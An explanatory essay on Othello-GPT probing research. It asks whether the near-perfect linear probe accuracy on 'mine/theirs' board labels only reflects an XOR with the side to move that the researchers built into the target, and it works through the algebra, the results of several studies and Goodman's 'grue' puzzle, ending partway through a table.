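# Whether side-relative probe targets move computation into the definition of the variable

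## Othello, the network that predicts its moves, and two ways to label the board

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations*, a study of whether a network that learns only from sequences forms some record of the process that produced them, or only statistics about which items tend to follow which. Othello suits the question because a short program can work out the board from the list of moves, so researchers can check what they find inside the network against the true board.

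Researchers' main tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some variable from a network's internal activations. Li and colleagues probed Othello-GPT for black and white discs, succeeded only with nonlinear probes, and concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe was almost perfect.

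### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. On each move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that at least one unbroken straight line of opposing discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips every disc in all such lines. A player who has no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins. Since four of the 64 squares are filled at the start, a game has at most 60 moves.

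The rest of this section uses one short example. In the notation of Li and colleagues, letters label the rows from top to bottom and numbers label the columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White has one disc left, on E4, and can legally reply at C4, C6 or E6. If White plays C6, D5 lies diagonally between white discs on C6 and E4, so it turns white again. Each player now has three discs, and it is Black's turn.

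The written record of this game so far is "C5, C6". It omits the colours of the discs and the fact that each player has flipped the disc on D5 once. Reconstructing the board requires replaying the game from the beginning. A move can also flip discs several squares away, and the same square can change colour many times before the game ends.

The side to move (the player whose turn it is) is easier to recover. Until someone passes, Black moves whenever the number of moves so far is even, and White moves whenever it is odd. But the move lists do not mark passes, as Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics*. When a player passes, the opponent moves twice in a row, and from then on the move count gives the wrong player until another pass corrects it.

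### Othello-GPT

The network is a small version of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and it represents each move in the input with 512 numbers. Cao and colleagues put its size at 25.3 million parameters. The original design treats a game as a sentence written in a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start).

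Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. After each move, the network assigns every square a probability of being played next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the move that actually followed. Because the moves are random, strategy doesn't help predict them, and the best possible prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal squares. The input doesn't include the board, the colours, the rules or the layout of the squares. Each square's name starts out as a random vector, so nothing in it marks C4 as the neighbour of B4.

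On games it had not seen in training, the network's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the withheld games was only 0.02%. A version trained on roughly 112,000 games between human players made an illegal first choice 5.17% of the time, but the dispute over labels concerns the network trained on random games.

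The network predicts legal moves slightly less often right after a pass. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) ran the released network on 1,000 new random games and found that it predicted a legal move at 99.94% of all positions and 98.67% of positions right after a pass.

The activations that researchers probe are the 512 numbers that the network holds at the position of each move. Write xₗ for these numbers after layer l. They begin as the vector for the square just played, and each layer then adds to them in two steps:

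m = xₗ + (the sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

xₗ₊₁ = m + MLP(m)

The attention heads bring in information from earlier moves. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their output to the running total, called the residual stream, and after the last layer one more matrix converts the total into a score for each square. Attention in this kind of network doesn't use later moves, so the activations at a given move depend only on the game up to that move.

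### Linear and nonlinear probes

To train a probe, a researcher leaves the network unchanged, collects its activations from many positions, and pairs each with the correct value of some variable. That variable is the probe's target. The researcher computes its values without the network, using a program that replays the game and reads off the board state.

A linear probe applies one matrix to the activations:

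p(x) = softmax(W x)

For a single square, W consists of three lists of 512 weights, one for each state the square can be in. Each list yields a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. The probe predicts the state with the highest score. Each list of weights is a direction in a 512-dimensional space, and its score measures how far the activations lie along that direction. The boundary between any two predicted states is flat. Reading the whole board takes 64 such probes.

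The nonlinear probe in these studies has one hidden layer between activations and answer:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

Here W₂ produces a set of intermediate values, the function ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ computes the three scores from the result. The ReLU step lets the probe respond to combinations of conditions, such as by giving a high score only when exactly one of two conditions holds, which no weighted sum of the two can do.

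This extra ability makes a good score harder to interpret. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes the extreme case, in which a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. Its success would then not show that the network had computed the board. A linear probe can do far less computation of its own, so many researchers infer that the network has already computed any variable that is linearly readable, meaning that a linear probe recovers it with high accuracy. Neither kind of probe can establish that the network uses the variable, but experiments that edit the activations can test this.

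### The colour target and the relative target

The colour target labels each square black, white or empty. The relative target labels it mine, theirs or empty, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues write "yours" for "theirs", and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) write "current" and "opponent" in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, but the labels mean the same thing. On an occupied square, the relative label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the disc's colour and the side to move.

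After the moves C5 and C6 in the example, the labels are these:

| Square | Colour target | Relative target, Black to move | Relative target, White to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | black | mine | theirs |
| D4 | black | mine | theirs |
| E5 | black | mine | theirs |
| C6 | white | theirs | mine |
| D5 | white | theirs | mine |
| E4 | white | theirs | mine |
| the other 58 | empty | empty | empty |

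It is Black's turn in the actual game, so the labels for Black to move apply. The last column lists the labels the same six discs would get if it were White's turn.

The disc on D4 is black at the start, after C5 and after C6, but its relative label goes from mine to theirs and back to mine. The disc on D5 goes from white to black and back to white, while its relative label stays theirs. As long as nobody passes, each move changes the relative label of every disc it leaves unchanged. A flipped disc keeps its label because its colour and the player to move both change.

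A researcher needs to know which side is to move to assign the relative labels. Nanda and colleagues used strict alternation, with black as "mine" at odd timesteps and white as "mine" at even ones. Cao and colleagues replayed each game and took the side to move from the rules. The two methods agree in games without passes but differ after a pass.

### What the probes found

Li and colleagues trained probes for the colour target on the activations after each of the eight layers. The error rate of the linear probes never fell below 20.4%. The best nonlinear probes, with one hidden layer, were wrong on only 1.7% of squares. Li and colleagues reported that the network keeps a representation of the board that appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

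The relative target came out of an attempt to understand single units in the network. Nanda noticed that some units were active on every other move, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. One unit in layer 5 seemed to respond to white on D1 together with black on E2 at odd moves, and to the reverse colours at even moves. This pattern is awkward to describe by colour, but relative to the player to move it is a single condition, with an opponent's disc on one square and the player's own on the other.

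Nanda and colleagues then systematically compared the two targets. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer, drawing on a pool of 3.5 million game sequences (about 100,000 samples were enough in practice), and tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games. The probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the relative target, but at best 75.0% on the colour target.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same contrast in a network of the same design that they trained themselves. Their best linear probes scored 75.8% on colour and 99.5% on the relative target, so the effect does not depend on a single training run.

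The table below gives all the accuracies in percent. The rows are the eight points in the network where each group measured, from earliest to last. The figures for Li and colleagues are 100 minus their error rates.

| Point | Linear, colour (Li and colleagues) | Nonlinear, colour (Li and colleagues) | Linear, colour (Nanda and colleagues) | Nonlinear, colour (Nanda and colleagues) | Linear, relative (Nanda and colleagues) | Linear, colour (Hazineh and colleagues) | Linear, relative (Hazineh and colleagues) |
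|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
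| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The colour scores from Nanda and colleagues almost certainly start one step earlier in the network than their relative scores. The first colour score, 62.2%, is what one would expect before any attention head has brought in earlier moves, whereas the first relative score, 90.9%, matches what Hazineh and colleagues measured after a complete layer. The gap of nearly 29 points in the first row therefore should not be read as a difference between the two targets at the same place in the network. The best scores are unaffected.

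After the first layer, the linear colour scores stay within about three points of one another in each study, while the nonlinear colour scores and the linear relative scores climb steadily through the middle layers. So the later layers add information about the board, but a linear probe for colour picks up hardly any of it. The linear relative probe also does better than the nonlinear colour probe at every depth, although it is simpler.

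The two original papers report different linear colour scores for the same network, 79.6% and 75.0%. The cause is unclear, but the way they split their data may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues divided individual pairs of activation and square state at random between training and validation, so positions from one game could fall in both sets. Nanda and colleagues tested on whole games held out from the probe's training. Garg later measured 74.5% on the released network, close to the lower figure. The difference between the two papers is small compared with the gap of twenty points or more between colour and the relative target.

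The relative score has also held up. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.4% on 10,000 test games, and Cao and colleagues obtained between 99.4% and 99.5% in the last three layers. Garg's probes, trained on much less data, scored slightly lower, at 98.6%.

Nobody in this literature disputes the measurements, but to compute the relative labels, the researcher has to combine each disc's colour with the side to move, which is a nonlinear step. The near-perfect linear score may show that the network itself stores the board as mine and theirs, or it may only show that the labelling now includes a computation that the nonlinear probe used to do.

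## The XOR between colour and side, and the places it can be put

Take a single occupied square and write three facts about it as +1 or −1:

- c is the colour of the disc: +1 for black, −1 for white.
- p is the side to move: +1 for Black, −1 for White.
- r is the relative state: +1 for mine, −1 for theirs.

So r is +1 when c and p have the same sign and −1 when they differ:

r = c · p

This is XOR written with signs, because r is −1 when exactly one of c and p is −1. Multiplying both sides by p gives the inverse, since p · p is always 1:

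c = r · p

After C5 and C6 in the example game, the disc on D5 is white and Black is to move, so c = −1 and p = +1. This gives r = −1, or theirs. Multiplying r by p recovers c = −1, or white.

The same step also gives p = c · r, so each of the three quantities is the XOR of the other two. The algebra therefore gives no reason to treat colour as basic and the relative state as derived. A linear probe can read whichever of the three quantities have their own directions in the activations.

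Both targets label empty squares the same way, so the XOR involves only the colour of the discs. Determining colour is harder than determining whether a square is occupied. A square stays occupied once someone plays there, and Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the moves is enough to tell occupied squares from empty ones.

### Why a linear probe for colour fails

Suppose the activations carry r along one direction and p along another. The linear relative probes already support this for r. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) provides evidence for p. Baldwin trained a new network of the same design on 5 million random games, with an extra token for passing. A linear probe for the next player to move quickly passed 99% accuracy. Its "black to play" and "white to play" directions were nearly negatives of each other, as one would expect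 if the network represents the side to move as a single signed quantity.

With r on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical axis, the four possible cases are the corners of a square:

| | r = −1 (theirs) | r = +1 (mine) |
|---|---|---|
| p = +1 (Black to move) | white | black |
| p = −1 (White to move) | black | white |

The two black cases are at opposite corners, and so are the two white ones. A linear probe has to separate them with a straight line. Its score for black over white has the form

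s = a·r + b·p + k

where a, b and k are numbers that training sets. The probe answers black when s is positive and white when s is negative. To get both black cases right, it needs a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding these gives 2k > 0. To get both white cases right, it needs a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which add up to 2k < 0. No k is both positive and negative, so no linear probe gets all four cases right.

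This is a classic result about neural networks. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, presents XOR as the simplest yes/no function that a single-layer perceptron, an early network that also thresholds a weighted sum, cannot compute.

A linear rule can still get three cases out of four. The rule s = r + p − 1 is positive only when the disc is mine and Black is to move. It answers black there and white everywhere else, and its one mistake is a black disc that is theirs with White to move. But standard training doesn't lead to this rule. The probes minimise cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it is. For a choice between black and white, the loss on one example is

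ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = c · s

The margin m is positive when the probe is right and grows with its confidence. If the four cases are equally common, the average margin is zero whatever the weights, because c·r, c·p and c each average to zero over the four corners. The loss curve bends upwards, so for a given average margin, the average loss is lowest when all the margins are equal. The minimum is therefore at m = 0 in every case, which requires a = b = k = 0. The trained probe ignores both directions and gives black and white even odds, at a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. The three-out-of-four rule has a higher average loss, about 0.997, because its one mistake has a margin of −3 and its correct answers have margins of only +1.

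Minimizing squared error gives the same solution. *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a page of student programming exercises, fits a linear regression to the four XOR cases and gets zero weights and a prediction of 0.5 for every input.

After t moves the board holds 4 + t discs, so an average of 34 of the 64 squares (53%) are occupied over the 59 positions in a full game at which the network predicts a move. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would score about 73.4%. The linear colour probes of Nanda and colleagues peaked at 75.0%, and Garg's scored 74.5%. A probe that recognised every empty square and got three-quarters of the colours right would score about 86.7%. The highest score from a linear colour probe, 79.6% by Li and colleagues, is about seven points lower.

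Accuracy is slightly above chance, probably partly because the four cases are not quite balanced. Each move adds a disc and flips at least one, so the player who has just moved tends to have more discs than usual. "Theirs" is therefore somewhat more common than "mine", and a linear probe can gain a little accuracy by favouring black when White is to move and white when Black is.

### Two hidden units repair the failure

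One hidden layer is enough to compute colour from r and p. The simplest construction uses two units:

c = ReLU(r + p) + ReLU(−r − p) − 1

The first unit is active only when the disc is mine and Black is to move. The second is active only when the disc is theirs and White is to move. In both situations the disc is black, and in the other two neither unit is active:

| r | p | ReLU(r + p) | ReLU(−r − p) | Sum minus 1 | Colour |
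|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | white |

The hidden layer moves the four cases to new coordinates, given by the outputs of its two units. The black cases land at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both white cases land at (0, 0). A straight line now separates the colours, so the last step of the probe, which is linear, can separate them. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same university course, explains that hidden layers in general turn the input into new coordinates in which the classes become separable.

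The nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues can do this computation. Their formula has no constant term to supply the −1, but two more hidden units can replace it. The score for black is ReLU(r + p) + ReLU(−r − p), and the score for white is ReLU(r − p) + ReLU(p − r). In each of the four cases, the correct colour scores 2 and the other scores 0. Four hidden units per square are therefore enough to recover colour almost perfectly from a relative representation, if the activations carry r and p cleanly.

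### Four places for one XOR

The hidden layer is only one of the places where a researcher can put this multiplication. Each row of the table describes a readout, the whole route from activations to an answer, that contains the XOR once:

| Where the XOR is | Target | Probe | Source of the side to move | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the target | relative | one linear probe | researcher, when labelling the data | Nanda and colleagues, Baldwin |
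| In the probe | colour | one probe with a hidden layer | the activations | Li and colleagues |
| In the data split | colour | two linear probes, one for each side to move | researcher, when choosing the probe | Nanda's first experiment |
| After the probe | relative | one linear probe, with its output multiplied by p | researcher, when reading the answer | Nanda's transfer test |

Putting the XOR in the target and putting it after the probe are mathematically the same. Let s be the probe's score for mine over theirs. On an occupied square, the cross-entropy loss for the relative target is ln(1 + e^(−r·s)). Replacing r with c · p turns this into

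ln(1 + e^(−c·(p·s)))

which is the loss for predicting colour with the score p · s. The two losses are equal on every example, so training finds the same weights in both cases. With all three states, multiplying by p means swapping the scores for black and white when White is to move and leaving the score for empty alone. The accuracy is the same too. The 99.6% that Nanda and colleagues report for the relative target is also the accuracy of a colour readout that applies their linear probe and then swaps the two answers on White's turns.

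Splitting the data gives the readout more freedom. Let w₊ and w₋ be the weights of the probes for positions with Black and White to move, respectively. If w₋ = −w₊, the split gives the same readout as before, because multiplying the weights by p has the same effect as multiplying the score by p. But training doesn't enforce this relation, since each probe is fitted only to its own half of the data. Both probes could succeed even if the network stored the discs along unrelated directions on the two players' turns. A single relative probe has to use the same weights at every move, so it must meet a stricter condition to succeed.

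When the XOR is in the probe, the probe has to get the side to move from the activations and learn from examples how to combine it with the relative state. The other three readouts take the side to move from outside the network, so they would work just as well on a network that stored r perfectly but didn't store p. They also depend on the researcher supplying the correct p. If the researcher takes p from the move number and a pass makes it wrong, the readout swaps the labels of every disc on the board.

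### Nanda's experiment with odd and even moves

The linear result first came from splitting the data by whose turn it was. In March 2023 (Baldwin's date), Nanda trained three linear probes on the released Othello-GPT, keeping the labels black, white and empty. The first used only positions with Black to play, which Nanda calls odd moves, the second used only positions with White to play, the even moves, and the third used all positions.

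The probes read the residual stream after layer 6. Nanda trained them on four million computer-generated games, which he said was far more than necessary. He minimised cross-entropy over the three states and left out the first five and last five positions of each game, because the network behaved oddly there. At the first move, for example, the activations were about 20 times as large as at any other. Nanda believed the original study had used whole games, which would make his task somewhat easier.

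He tested the probes on the middle moves of 100 games, about 5,000 positions. A linear probe for colour was close to perfect within its own half of the moves. So linear probes can recover colour when the side to move is the same throughout the data, as the algebra predicts, because colour equals r when p is fixed at +1 and −r when p is fixed at −1.

Nanda then applied the Black-to-play probe to the White-to-play positions without retraining it, and swapped its answers for black and white. It still did fairly well, though with lower accuracy in the corners, and the White-to-play probe also transferred well to the Black-to-play positions. This test puts the XOR after the probe, because the researcher applies one set of weights everywhere and reverses the answer on the other player's turns. The Black-to-play probe also worked on activations after layer 4 without retraining, though less well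 after layers 3 and 7.

The weights showed the same reversal. For each square, Nanda subtracted each probe's white direction from its black direction, which leaves one direction that separates the two colours. The two probes' resulting directions were nearly negatives of each other.

The reversal is expected if the network stores r along the same direction on both players' turns, and nothing in the training procedure forced it. If the network had stored colour along one fixed direction, the two probes would have pointed the same way, and swapping the answers would have made nearly all of them wrong. If it had used unrelated directions on the two players' turns, each probe would have worked on the turns it was trained on and failed on the other player's, with or without the swap. The test was small and covered only the middle of the game, but in the later study a single relative probe trained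 on both players' turns got almost every square right.

The reversal also explains why a probe trained on all the moves together fails. Suppose a probe gives the r direction a weight of a. On Black's turns the score a·r has the same sign as the colour, and the margin is +a. On White's turns the same score has the wrong sign, and the margin is −a. With equal numbers of both, the average loss is

½ ln(1 + e^(−a)) + ½ ln(1 + e^(a))

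This is lowest at a = 0. With a weight of 2, for instance, the probe gets half the discs right at a loss of 0.127 each and half wrong at a loss of 2.127 each, an average of 1.127. Any weight that helps on one player's turns hurts more on the other's, so training pushes it towards zero. More data doesn't help. Access to p doesn't help either, because a linear probe can only add p to its score, and the reversal requires multiplying by it. Nanda calls this "a pathological example for linear probes".

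He later thought it would have been cleaner to train one probe on all moves and reverse the labels on one player's turns. Nanda and colleagues did this in the paper that followed, moving the XOR from the data split to the target. Baldwin also relabelled the boards instead of splitting the moves, accounting for passes.

### What the original nonlinear probe may have computed

If the network stores r and p linearly, the success of the original nonlinear probe is easy to explain. Nanda speculated that the probe had learned to extract two features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and compute their XOR. The nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found would then be in their probe, and the underlying board representation would be linear.

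Nanda learned afterwards that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had discussed the original result with Martin Wattenberg, one of its authors. As Nanda understood it, Olah had predicted that the probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

The accuracies fit the conjecture. If the hidden layer mainly combines r with p, it should add little accuracy when the target already includes that step. In Garg's experiments, the hidden layer raised accuracy on colour by nearly 15 points, to 89.2%, but on the relative target the nonlinear probe did 0.1 points worse than the linear one. The conjecture also explains why nonlinear colour probes score below linear relative probes at every depth. The colour probes have to recover the same r and then combine it with p, and they can make errors in that second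 step.

A control in the original study rules out a more extreme possibility, that the probe's hidden layer worked out most of the board by itself from traces of the moves. When Li and colleagues probed a network with random weights, the best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 25.4%, hardly better than the 26.7% of the best linear one. The hidden layer therefore needs something that training put into the activations, but we can't tell from this control whether that something is r and p.

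Nobody appears to have examined the original probe's weights to see whether it computes the XOR. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of its second layer and found a pattern that loosely resembled the board's grid, but the XOR would have to begin in the first layer, where r and p would be combined. They also found that accuracy rose with the number of hidden units. Four per square would be enough in the ideal case, but a wider probe is also easier to train, so the rise is weak evidence either way.

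A direct test would be to find the direction for the side to move in the released network, reverse only the activations' component along it, and give the result to the nonlinear probe. If the probe computes r · p, its answer should switch between black and white on every occupied square. If it gets the colours in some other way, most of its answers should stay the same.

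## What it can mean to move computation into the target

The objection to the linear result, that the relabelling did the work of the original probe's hidden layer, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The relative target is a nonlinear function of disc colour and the side to move.
2. A linear probe succeeds on the relative target but not on the colour target.
3. The route from the activations to the colours still needs the same XOR.
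4. The linear result therefore comes from the choice of target, not from how the network stores the board.

The premises are true, apart from some details, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

Premise 1 is correct, since r = c · p. But whether a function is linear depends on its inputs, and this premise treats colour and the side to move as the inputs. The network receives a list of squares, and has to compute a disc's colour just as it has to compute its relative state.

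Premise 2 holds for probes trained on all the moves together, but Nanda found that a linear probe reads colour almost perfectly on one player's turns alone. Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to pick out the discs that the latest move had flipped. Its best F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, was 97.1%. A flip is the same event whether one describes discs by colour or by owner, so the labels for this target involve no XOR with the side to move.

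Premise 3 is true only because of what this network stores. Compare two imaginary networks, one that stores r and p along separate directions and one that stores c and p:

| | Network storing r and p | Network storing c and p |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, relative target | succeeds | fails |
| Linear probe, colour target | fails | succeeds |

The researcher's labels are the same in both columns, so the columns differ because the networks differ. Othello-GPT's results match the left column. They also rule out a network that stores each of the three quantities along its own direction, because both probes would succeed on it. The objection that we have learned nothing about how the network stores the board therefore relies on a fact about how it stores the board.

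Someone who complains that the result "comes from the choice of target" could mean three things. They could mean that constructing the labels does part of the computation credited to the network, which is wrong. They could mean that the phrase "the board is linearly represented" leaves out a step, and whether it does depends on what "the board" means. Or they could mean that researchers picked the target because it fit well, which is a real concern.

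### What the labels contribute

Training uses the labels to fit the probe's weights W, and testing uses them to score its predictions. On a new game, the probe receives only the activations, with no separate input for whose turn it is.

W cannot contain that information either, because the same weights apply at every move. If the disc on D4 is black after both move 10 and move 11, its correct relative label changes from mine to theirs. Fixed weights can get both labels right only if the activations change accordingly. The network must therefore have already combined colour and side, or computed the relative state in some other way.

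A researcher who wants the colours back does have to supply the side to move, or read it from the activations with another probe. This is a single yes/no fact for the whole position. To see how little of the board it contains, take any two discs i and j. Because p · p = 1,

rᵢ · rⱼ = (cᵢ · p)(cⱼ · p) = cᵢ · cⱼ

so the two targets always agree on whether two discs belong to the same player. On a board with 34 discs, 33 comparisons with one chosen disc fix how all the discs divide between the players. The only thing left to settle is which group is which, and the two targets differ only in how they name the groups. Working out the groups means keeping track of every flip in the game, and the researcher's relabelling does none of that for the network.

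Because a linear probe can't combine this one fact with the rest, it can predict colour poorly even when the network has computed almost the entire board state.

### What "the board" means

The claim that "the board is linearly represented" in Othello-GPT is true as far as storage goes, without any omitted computation, if "the board" means which discs are mine and which are theirs. If it means the colours of the discs, the claim is false, and anyone who defends it with the relative probe has left out the multiplication that converts "mine" and "theirs" into colours.

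Nanda and colleagues mostly word this carefully. In the abstract they report "a closely related linear representation of the board", and in the conclusion they specify that the linear encoding is relative to the player at each timestep. They also say that their results don't contradict the original study. But in the results section they write that "the emerged board state is linearly encoded", without specifying that the encoding is relative to the player.

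Later papers vary in the same way. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* keeps the condition, describing the board as linearly decodable from an "egocentric" perspective. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites the result as evidence that linear probes can recover "the board state", without specifying which labels. Yet the survey also warns that evidence that one feature is linearly represented doesn't justify the same claim about another. Colour and relative state are different features in this sense, even though one extra bit converts each into the other.

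The distinction also affects what the result implies for the hypothesis that the survey reviews. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent all the features they use as linear directions. Colour is a counterexample, and the relative state is supporting evidence, only if the network uses the variable in question. A probe's accuracy can't settle whether it does.

Stated in full, the finding is that linear probes can read the side to move and the relative state of each square, but not the colours, which are the product of the two. This version makes the multiplication explicit, and both original papers are consistent with it.

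### A target chosen after another had failed

The concern about how researchers arrived at the target is harder to dismiss. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that researchers turned to relative labels only after linear probes had failed on colour. Good discoveries often happen this way, but a researcher who can keep changing the target will eventually find one on which a linear probe succeeds, whatever the network does.

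Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, put this problem in mathematical form. All three worked on the original Othello study, and Wattenberg also worked on the one that found the linear probe. Their definition has the following parts, here filled in for Othello:

- w is the game as it was played, including the board.
- α(w) is what the network receives, the list of moves.
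- f₁ is the part of the network up to the layer under study, so f₁(α(w)) is the activations.
- g is the probe.
- φ is the rule that assigns the labels, so φ(w) is the target.

The activations contain a model of the world if

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every w, or nearly so, since real networks make mistakes. With no further conditions, anyone can satisfy this equation. Pick any function g of the activations and define φ(w) as whatever g outputs. The fit is then perfect and says nothing interesting about the network. If g is very complicated, a good fit again says little about f₁, because the probe may have done the work.

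Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher specifies in advance. The usual choice for g is linear functions. For φ, where the world has no precise mathematical form, they suggest functions that a person can reasonably understand, though they admit this class is vague.

The Othello dispute fits this scheme, because the XOR moved from g to φ between the original study and the later one. Whether that is acceptable depends on which labels count as simple. "Mine, theirs or empty" is about as easy for a person to understand as "black, white or empty", so the class of understandable labels includes both. One could instead allow only labels that are linear in colour, which would exclude the relative target, or equally only labels that are linear in the relative state, which would exclude colour. Choosing between these two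 classes requires an answer to the original question.

Suppose a target for an occupied square may depend only on the disc's colour, c, and the side to move, p, and must determine the colour once the side is known. The label must then be either c or −c on Black's turns, and likewise on White's turns. This gives four possible targets: c, −c, c · p and −c · p. The minus signs only swap the names of the two labels, so there are two distinct targets, colour and relative state. With only two targets to try, a researcher has little opportunity to find one that fits by luck.

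If researchers could choose between the two targets separately for each of the 64 squares, there would be 2⁶⁴ combinations. If they could replace p with any yes/no function of the game's history, they could find a target to fit almost anything. Nanda and colleagues made one choice for the whole board, using a fact that the rules of Othello already refer to. They got the idea from units that were active on alternate moves, not from trying labels until one scored well, and the result held up in a network that Hazineh and colleagues trained separately. This makes a chance fit very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the relative state.

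### Two interchangeable targets, and "grue"

A defender of the relative target can also reply that the objection works equally well against the colour target. If the linear probe had succeeded on colour, a critic could have pointed out that c = r · p, so the colour labels are a nonlinear function of the relative state and the side to move. By the original reasoning, the linear result would then be due to an XOR built into the colour target. Anyone who accepts one version of the argument has to accept the other, and then a linear result could never count in favour of either target.

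This reply removes one reason for calling the relative target artificial, but gives no reason to think that it is the network's own variable. The training data alone don't give one either, because two different programs could generate the same lists of moves. One could store colours and change only the discs that flip, while the other could store mine and theirs and swap the labels after every move. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes the general problem that several sets of hidden variables can fit the observed data equally well, so the data alone don't identify the true ones.

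Nelson Goodman posed a famous version of this puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some time t and found them all green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue. "Bleen" is the reverse, blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two generalisations disagree about emeralds first examined after t, since a grue one would be blue.

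With +1 and −1 for the two values of each fact, this has the same structure as Othello:

| | Goodman's example | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| First quantity | green or blue | black or white |
| Second quantity | examined before t or not | Black or White to move |
| Their product | grue or bleen | mine or theirs |

Goodman argues that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions a time if one starts with "green" and "blue". But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", since a thing is green if it is examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen. The two languages are symmetrical, so the definitions alone can't show which words are more basic. The objection that "mine" mentions the player to move, while "black" doesn't, fails for the same reason.

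Goodman breaks the tie by entrenchment. People have used "green" in far more successful generalisations than "grue", so he prefers "green" when the two conflict. In Othello, this would favour colour, since the rules and most Othello programs describe discs as black and white. But Goodman was asking which words people should use in their predictions, and human habits of description have no bearing on which quantity a particular network stores.

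Before t, a gemologist can't distinguish "green" from "grue" by experiment, because every emerald examined so far fits both labels. Nanda's probe for Black's turns had the same ambiguity, because "black" and "mine" were the same label throughout its training data. But a researcher can test the probe at once on White's turns, which correspond to the time after t and make up about half of the turns. On those turns, the probe's answers mostly matched "mine" and not "black".

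So although the definitions are symmetric, only one of the targets has its own direction in the activations. This shows which quantity the network stores in a linearly readable form. To find out which quantity the network uses, we have to look at what the later layers do.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne proposed another way to separate "green" from "grue". People can recognise a green thing by looking at it, but they need to know the time to recognise a grue one. By this test, colour would be the more basic quantity for someone looking at an Othello board, who can see that a disc is black without knowing whose turn it is. Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, so whether colour is also more basic for the network depends on how each target relates to that list.

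### What each target costs to compute from the moves

Suppose Black plays the odd moves, White plays the even ones, and nobody passes. Take a disc that a player placed at move s, and consider the board after t moves. If no later move has flipped it:

- the disc is black if s is odd, and white if s is even.
- the disc is mine if t − s is odd, and theirs if t − s is even.

The relative rule works because the player about to make move t + 1 also made moves t − 1, t − 3 and so on. If later moves have flipped the disc, each flip reverses both answers. Writing F for the number of flips, the two targets are

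c = −(−1)^(s + F)

r = −(−1)^(t − s + F)

The four starting discs also fit these formulas if we treat the black ones as placed at move −1 and the white ones as placed at move 0. In the example game, after C5 and C6, t is 2:

| Disc | s | F | s + F | Colour | t − s + F | Relative state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
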